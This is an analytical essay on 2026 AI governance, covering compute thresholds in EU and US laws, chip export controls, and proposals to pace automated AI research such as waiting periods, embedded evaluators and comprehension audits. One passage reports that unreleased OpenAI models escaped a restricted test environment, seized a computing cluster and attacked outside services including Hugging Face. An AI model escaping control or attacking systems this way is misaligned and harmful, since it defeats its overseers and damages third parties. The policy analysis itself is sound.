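Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on his choice to count only people alive today. He supposes that successful superintelligence could extend life expectancy to about 1,400 years. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, about what a middle-aged person has left anyway, so a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable in his simplest model. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations would accept far less risk and wait longer.

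Even a long, well-used delay may leave considerable danger. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carried out the plan.

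## Laws and limits on computing power

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to decide which models to cover, but they don't freeze or cap the amount developers can use. US export controls do reduce the supply of computing power, by keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies, and so do local restrictions on building data centres.

### Why regulators count computing power

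Regulators cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a rule that applies before or during training needs something they can measure in advance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) gives four reasons why compute became that measure: regulators can count it, they can detect it, sellers can withhold it, and only a few companies make the chips. Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

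Compute also helped to predict capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes the "scaling laws" that link a model's performance to the compute and data used in pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. A government could use scaling laws to estimate roughly how capable a model would be before anyone trained it, and to limit its rules to the rich companies best able to bear the cost.

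### What the rules require

| Rule | Covers | Status in December 2026 | Effect on development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or others the Commission designates | In force; enforceable since August 2026 | Duties; the Commission can block sales in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 | Duties only |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same models as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties only |
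| US Executive Order 14110 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, and very large data centres | Revoked in January 2025 | None now |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 51, a model can also qualify because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute (reproduced in DATUREX, *Art. 51 AI Act*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

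Those powers could delay a release in Europe, and the lost sales would leave a company less money for chips. But a company can keep training a model and using it for research without selling it. Anthropic's staff were already working with unreleased models when METR visited, so a sales ban would leave most of the feedback from AI to AI research intact.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it (Alston & Bird, 2026). Under its main provisions, which New York's law shares, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and must report critical safety incidents (Davis Polk).

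New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amendments the following March. The amended act still differs from California's law in giving the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so some changes won't need a new law.

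The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and another for data centres able to perform 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. If those challenges succeed, the public will lose information about AI companies, but the pace of training will barely change because the state laws don't restrict it.

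### How a fixed threshold erodes

If algorithms become g times as efficient every year, a model that takes C FLOP to train today will take C/g^t FLOP after t years. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table applies the formula to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. The last column shows when a single H100, running at 40% of its top speed, could train an equally capable model in a year. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip commonly used as a unit of computing power.

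| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed in two years | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until one H100 is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years | 7.5 years |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 1 year | 3.6 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months | 2 years |

*The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The dates in the last column are probably too early, though, because the most important advances save much less compute in small training runs than in large ones.

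The erosion of the threshold by more efficient training matters most for companies behind the leaders. The leading companies have increased training compute about fivefold a year, so their new models stay above 10^26 FLOP however efficient training becomes. A follower can match last year's best model with less compute and may fall outside the law. If a government made the threshold a maximum, the leaders would also train at the limit, and their models would improve as fast as their algorithms did.

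A low enough cap on computing power might also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need chips to test ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Even a cap of eight H100 chips would have allowed about half of them. This suggests that compute limits alone would not stop algorithmic progress, but the count gives minor adjustments and major advances equal weight.

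Fixed thresholds also cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing power gets cheaper. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so.

A law's computing threshold should rise with the size of the largest training runs if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models, but it should fall as algorithms improve if the law is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger. A regulator who raises the threshold to spare ordinary models will also exempt more models as capable as those that prompted the law.

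### Capability that training compute misses

Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from techniques other than pretraining. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, US companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. Reinforcement learning is a form of training, so its compute counts towards a cumulative threshold such as the EU's 10^25 FLOP. But the scaling laws that made that threshold a rough guide to capability came from pretraining, and they may not hold when reinforcement learning makes up more of the total.

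*Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches a duty to inference, the computing done when someone uses a model. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 when it uses much more inference.

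A developer pays for training once but for inference with every answer. For a chatbot with a billion users, making each answer many times more expensive would cost far more than a bigger training run. But the extra inference could be well worth paying for if someone wants a model to find one serious security flaw. The loophole is therefore most useful for rare, valuable or dangerous tasks.

AI research is one of those tasks. Running millions of AI researchers uses inference compute, so a company could automate its whole laboratory without training another model above any threshold. The laws' thresholds apply to the computing power used to train a model, not to the amount of research the model then does.

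Developers can also build on models trained by others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the answers of a better one. Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it learned from 800,000 examples generated by the company's most powerful model. The small model's training compute gives little indication of where that ability came from.

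### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to revise the compute threshold more often. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes thresholds at which development must pause, points to the EU AI Act as a model because the Commission can revise its threshold through a delegated act, without full approval by Parliament. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study prepared for the Commission's research centre, proposed regular reviews. It also suggested that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pretraining, which would give months of warning before a model was finished. The Commission may not use its power to revise the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to review the threshold that year, but that criteria for identifying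 systemic risk by other means were not a priority.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes counting inference compute as well as training compute, using a weighted sum of their logarithms. With equal weights, a model trained with a hundredth of another's compute would score the same if it used a hundred times as much inference compute. But anyone who runs a model can increase its inference compute, so it could cross the threshold after its release without the developer changing anything.

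A law can also apply to companies instead of models. New York moved in this direction when it changed its definition of a "large frontier developer" to depend on revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Better algorithms don't make a revenue threshold less effective, and a duty on a whole company could cover models it never releases. But a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would have little revenue, and New York's law still applies only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold.

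Caputo favours more transparency, closer monitoring of data, inference compute and new algorithms, and more capable regulators. Companies would find such a system harder to evade than a single compute threshold, but also harder to predict. A threshold is still useful for deciding which companies to question first. Caputo thinks the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP will matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the regulator has too few staff to examine every general-purpose model.

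### How far AI improves while a law is made

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. At its long-run rate of one doubling about every 196 days, METR's time horizon would double about six times in that period, a rise of roughly 70-fold. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, it would double almost ten times.

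| Step | Time taken | Doublings at four months each | Rise in the time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 39 months | 9.8 | about 900 times |
| Postponement of EU duties for high-risk uses | 16 months | 4 | 16 times |
| Postponement of EU duties for high-risk products | 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| RAISE Act, from passage to taking effect | 18 months | 4.6 | about 25 times |
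| SB 53, from signature to taking effect | 3 months | 0.8 | 1.7 times |

A 2026 amendment introduced the two postponements. It moved the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for AI used in areas such as policing, hiring and education, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* attributes the delay partly to member states that struggled to appoint enforcers and partly to a lack of official guidance. The Commission missed its February deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

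These duties concern how people use AI, so postponing them makes little difference to how fast the leading models improve. But the protections will take effect when AI is much more capable than the systems the drafters had in mind. The compute threshold has a similar problem. Bertuzzi traces it to the technology of late 2023, and the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026, about eight doublings later at the recent pace.

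If doublings keep getting shorter, a fixed delay spans more and more of them. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the formula reaches infinity after 40 months, almost exactly as long as the EU took to pass its AI Act. A legislature that began work at the start of such an acceleration could not expect its assumptions to hold by the time it finished.

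An agency that already has the legal power can act much faster. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, put a major new rule into effect three days after releasing it. But BIS had taken a year and a half to replace an earlier rule that it had decided not to enforce.

### Export controls as a test

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to keep its lead over a rival. The policy is also the closest thing to a test of whether limiting compute slows an AI developer. If it does, Chinese models should lag behind American ones.

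Every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Release dates may understate the gap, because US companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the gap to account for this.

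The difference in Arena scores between the best American and Chinese models is compatible with a lag of several months, although it has been widely reported as a percentage that seems to suggest a much smaller gap. The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford's AI Index that the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one. That percentage means little because Arena scores, like the ECI, have no true zero. The scores are based on people choosing between the answers of two models, and the leaders had 1,503 and 1,464 points. A gap of 39 points implies that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

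It is much harder to show that export controls caused the lag. There is no similar country free of the controls to compare China with, and Chinese companies also have less money. Kyle Chan told Congress in April that both export controls and limited capital constrain Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls.

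Smuggling and renting also weaken the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power, though the figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Other companies rented computing power from chips they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention renting out computing power. Data centres in Southeast Asia then filled with chips for Chinese customers.

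Finally, Chinese companies can learn from the leaders. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, as described by ChinaTalk. On past trends, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes about half of that gap. The growth rates used earlier for a compute freeze give a similar lead before distillation. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute is ln 16 / ln 13.5 = 1.07 years behind, or about 13 months.

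That calculation gives the effect of a compute shortage, whatever caused it. The AI Futures Project has estimated that export controls make computing power about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If that were their only effect, a fixed budget would buy 1/1.6 as much compute, causing a delay of about two months, and the rest of the shortage would come from smaller budgets. But export controls may also leave a company unable to assemble a large enough cluster of the best chips at any price. The share of the lag that export controls caused is therefore uncertain, and two months is closer to a minimum.

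### The rule on rented chips and Huawei's alternative

The November 2026 rule targets the rental of computing power. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere abroad that gives companies with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s. The limit counts computing power used for inference as well as for training, so it avoids one weakness of the training thresholds.

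ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the Chinese computing power suitable for training leading models. For every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops, China's supply would be a bit more than a month further behind by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require stopping roughly half of the rented compute. Whether the rule stops that much depends on enforcement. It exempts compute used only for recommending content, which regulators may find hard to tell apart from other work, and it doesn't clearly cover data centres inside the United States.

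Early reports suggest that the rule is having an effect. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu AI has delayed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips, and that China's lag could grow to nine months. But existing providers have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule has hardly begun to restrict them. Anthropic and OpenAI also tightened their defences against distillation that autumn, and Anthropic thinks this cut the data that others harvest from its models by 90–99%. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

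Chinese chips cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

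Horinger's 81,000 H100s, running at 40% of their top speed, could still perform 10^26 operations in about 18 days, enough to pass a legal threshold. Export controls can keep a country well behind the leaders without keeping it below any particular level of capability, because the compute needed to reach that level keeps falling.

An equally severe shortage would probably delay progress more if it applied worldwide than it has in China. Chinese laboratories can copy methods that companies with more chips have already tested. Under a worldwide limit, nobody would have a leader to copy, and fewer experiments would slow the search for better algorithms. A sixteenfold cut would then delay progress by at least the full 13 months, rather than the seven that Epoch AI observes. Even that is only about a year, and the cut is far larger than any government has proposed for its own companies.

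### Local opposition to data centres

Americans who oppose data centres near their homes may restrict computing power without meaning to regulate AI development. They usually object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, and their opposition has already led developers to cancel projects.

Unlike the AI laws, local restrictions on building data centers can reduce the number of chips in use, and they affect experiments and inference as well as training. But a company that loses a site in one town can often build in another, or abroad, so the most likely results are delays and higher costs.

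Local opposition to construction would have a small effect unless it spread widely. If AI computing power would otherwise grow 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of the capacity at the end of that year would be new. If opposition stopped a tenth of the new construction and companies built none of it elsewhere, total capacity would end up 7% lower, a delay of about three weeks. Stopping half of it would delay capacity by about four months. Algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, so AI capability would be delayed by less.

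## Proposals to limit the automation of AI research

If AI can speed up its own research using chips that companies already have, a limit on new chips may come too late. In 2026 several groups therefore proposed limiting the automation of AI research, which happens inside companies and often involves models that nobody outside them can use.

Governments might also miss the acceleration. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that they may not recognise new threats, such as AI that helps with weapons or cyberattacks, until it is too late to prepare. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI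 to disclose the incident.

### What a rule could measure

A rule could limit the share of research that AI does, the computing power that internal AI agents use, or the rate at which models improve. It could also require people to approve more of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that cover all of these and discusses how each could mislead. The metrics are meant to inform decisions, and companies would have more reason to exploit their weaknesses if a legal limit depended on them.

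| What the rule limits or requires | How to measure it | How the number could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of research done by AI | Staff surveys, or software that tracks how researchers spend their time | Staff stop counting tasks that AI has taken over |
| Computing power used by internal agents | Company records of what each job on its chips is for | Companies sort similar jobs into different categories |
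| Rate of capability gain | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed benchmark score | The gain may come from bigger training runs, not from AI's help |
| Human approval | Lists of what AI may do without permission | People grant exceptions easily or approve work without reading it |

Anthropic already publishes a figure for AI's share of its research. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. Anthropic could easily meet a legal cap of 20% without changing the work. If Claude led 260 tasks out of 1,000, staff could split their own 740 tasks into 1,040 smaller ones, which would lower Claude's share to 20%.

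The share of research tasks done by AI is also a poor measure of how fast research is moving, because the tasks left to people can delay the rest. Raising that share from 90% to 95% halves the work left to people, which could double the maximum pace of research. Chan and colleagues warn that automating one last bottleneck could accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

Computing power is easier to count because companies already track it to plan their spending. Comparing internal use with customers' use would help separate automation from ordinary business growth. But a fixed cap on the computing power used by internal agents would allow more agents as models became cheaper to run. If the cost of running a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, the cap would have to fall at the same rate to keep the AI workforce the same size. Regulators could instead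 track computing power as a share of research spending, which is easy to calculate, but that share also rises when chips get more expensive or a company starts a bigger training run.

A limit on the rate of capability gain would target what regulators care about. However, regulators could enforce it only after a model existed, and the measurements are too rough for a precise limit. METR's estimates of how much Anthropic had sped up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions, so the company could plausibly claim to be on either side of a limit of 1.5 times.

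Chan and colleagues note that companies, which would collect most of these numbers themselves, might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations check the results or run the surveys, and that companies report the most sensitive figures, such as how they divide their computing power, confidentially to governments.

### Checking that people understand the work

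Requiring human approval does little if the people approving the work don't understand it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who wrote that "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". An OpenAI researcher said he barely looks at raw code any more. In leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code has grown, and human reviewers write fewer comments per line than they used to.

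One proposal is for "comprehension audits". An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. As a group, they must know its design and how it behaves in detail, but they don't have to explain why a neural network acts as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. If they fail, development and releases that depend on the work stop until they can explain it. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything.

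Requiring proof that researchers understand the work before AI development can continue would hold automation to a pace people can follow, without anyone having to set a maximum share of research for AI to do. Such proof would also be harder to fake than a signature. But auditors would see only a sample of the work, and researchers could understand each piece well while the whole programme still accelerated. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme that sets this requirement.

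### The letter from AI companies' staff

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. "Pacing" means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models without stopping it. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced the text the next day, when it had 1,224 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the letter.

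The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not say when a slowdown should happen.

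About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the 28th, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind, according to a count that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. These percentages cover all employees, so they don't show how many researchers agreed.

Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter was too mild. He pointed out that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, while many signatories may have had the end of human control in mind. Zvi thought the ambiguity was deliberate and sensible, because it let people sign even if they disagreed about how great the danger is. The signatures show that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but because the letter is ambiguous, they don't show which rule those insiders would accept.

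### The Institute for Progress plan

The Institute for Progress turned the letter's request into an "if-then" plan. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for that research. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research, to defences against AI misuse, or to products that spread existing AI more widely. The plan aims to prevent extreme cases, such as an improvement as large as Mythos every day, but AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

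None of the plan's 23 recommendations would slow American AI research now. Most would give the government better information, more staff or ways to check compliance with an agreement. Two would help the United States build and power more data centres, which would ease one of the limits on AI progress. The Institute wants the extra capacity to protect the American lead over China, because it thinks keeping that lead would leave more time to manage the risks.

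The recommendation closest to a limit on automation is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines. These would cover thresholds for unacceptable risk, the human oversight that automated research needs, and how companies should divide resources between capabilities and safety. The Institute also wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and to be able to place its staff inside AI companies.

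The plan leaves CAISI to choose the thresholds, so it doesn't solve the measurement problem. The Institute argues that preparing is still worthwhile, because a government surprised by rapid progress might resort to a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centres.

It also supports disclosure rules in bills before Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports about internal models, including any that had shown they could greatly speed up AI research without being prompted to. These rules could reveal an acceleration early but would not stop it.

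### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, said that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Amodei was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

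He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines five elements for a law on leading AI companies. The table compares them with what Anthropic had done or promised by then, drawing on *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) and *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026).

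| Element | Done | Promised | Urged as law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Has begun assessing internal training and use | – | Required whenever a leading model starts training or internal use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests models before release | – | Government or licensed testers, with power to block training and release |
| Embedded evaluators | METR has begun work | Continuing access | Required at every leading company |
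| Waiting period before a new model helps to improve the next | – | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Pacing | Postponed its next pretraining run from November; paused general release of new leading models | No start before January, or later if safety work falls short | Power to block models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities |

Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Postponing pretraining and waiting to use a new model could slow research directly, while pausing public releases protects outsiders from misuse but leaves Anthropic free to use the same models for research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment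 of one model.

Amodei's demands in November went well beyond a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in October. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the bill would let a federal judge suspend a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Faster research alone would not meet that standard. The draft would also override some state AI laws, whereas in November Amodei wanted states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

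### What embedded evaluators can enforce

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says these evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. For instance, they could look at computing records to see whether researchers had used a new model during its waiting period.

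Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, and kept the right to redact confidential information and to ask for a delay in publication.

Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that evaluators get less access than employees, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. This matters more if the public wants to judge a company's pace independently than if evaluators only have to confirm that the company kept a specific promise. Anthropic's cuts to METR's earlier report made its pace difficult to judge independently.

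Zvi also doubts that risk reports, tests and audits will have much effect unless somebody can reject a bad one. A company could technically comply with a reporting rule while hiding the practices that matter. Amodei's proposed power to block training would partly address this objection, but evaluators don't have that power now.

### How much a waiting period could slow research

For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei's proposed law would set a longer wait and let a qualified agency extend it substantially.

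A wait doesn't stop research, because the company can continue with its older models. If research goes s times as fast with the new model, waiting W days delays the next advance by

W × (1 − 1/s)

days. The table gives the delay for each new model.

| Speed of research with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
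| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The delay is small when a new model helps only a little and approaches the full waiting period when the model helps a lot. A wait would therefore restrict ordinary progress less than an intelligence explosion. It would also set a minimum time between a model and any later model it helped build. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 such steps a year, and a 90-day wait about four. According to Ord's argument, such a minimum would prevent growth from reaching infinity in a finite time.

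A waiting period would not limit how much better each new model was. A company could make fewer, larger advances or, under Amodei's version, a series of small ones that each fell short of "significantly greater" capability. The company might also use a partly trained model before the waiting period began. Regulators would also have to separate safety research from capability research, although a method that makes a model follow instructions better can serve both.

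In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly weak. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would then gain only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during them. If each generation doubled the speed of research and work continued with the older model during the waits, the gain would be 42 days.

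With a 90-day wait, Häggström's calculation would give 540 days, about a year and a half. It supports his criticism of Anthropic's voluntary measure more than his conclusion that the company should stop altogether. That conclusion depends on his view that AI is likely to destroy humanity if development continues, and on whether rivals would stop too. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he believes AI can be built safely.

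### Anthropic's own trigger

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing dangerous capabilities, already contains a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI progress. Chan and colleagues describe this acceleration as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

This threshold is difficult to apply because someone has to estimate the normal pace and then work out how much of any increase came from AI. On METR's central estimates, AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is below the threshold. But METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was probably improving faster than its average for 2018 to 2024. Measured against that slower average, the same progress could be more than twice as fast.

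METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold by mid-July. If they had, that did not stop the company from finishing three more models by October.

Other companies use different standards. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind's policy recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. Protecting such a model from theft could stop others from using it, but the company could continue its own AI development at full speed.

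Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on staff productivity and how AI agents do their research. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has said what values would trigger limits. They also cite a researcher who doubted that any good trigger exists, because the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people fear.

### AI as a tool and AI in charge

Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, would restrict AI that is in charge of AI research but not AI that is used as a tool for it. He signed the staff letter, saying he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

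Ball's distinction would spare ordinary uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, which companies have relied on for years, and would focus regulation on the point where people lose control over the direction of research. But much current work falls between the two categories. When Claude "leads" a task, it does most of the work and a person approves the result. That person might be directing the research or merely signing off on it, so Ball's rule would need something like a comprehension audit to tell the difference.

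The larger problem is that research can accelerate while AI is still a tool, as METR found at Anthropic. A ban on putting AI in charge of research would not have prevented any of that acceleration. Such a ban could help preserve human control, but limiting the pace would require another rule as well.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, objects to AI companies setting their own pace. A company that chooses its own limit can also drop it when a rival gets ahead. Amodei agrees that self-regulation by large technology companies isn't a complete solution, and wants governments to require what Anthropic now does voluntarily. He defends acting first on the grounds that laws take time. That is a reasonable argument for voluntary measures now, but those measures still aren't binding. The October draft also shows that a company's preferred law can be narrow.

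Others doubt that Anthropic is sincere. After Clark and Favaro called in June for an option to slow AI, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of warning about catastrophe and racing ahead anyway. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of the company's share sale.

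Postponing a training run sets a company back. Parekh reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a lot when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem troubled. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how much the delay will eventually hurt the company.

### Whether any measure has slowed progress

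No measure aimed at automated research had produced a visible slowdown by early December 2026. The staff letter asked for tools that don't yet exist, the Institute for Progress made recommendations, and embedded evaluators observe research without limiting it. METR's evidence up to October shows Anthropic accelerating.

The US government restricted some models in the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June because of export controls and restored it on 1 July, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. These restrictions affected who could use the models, but they are not evidence that research inside the companies slowed.

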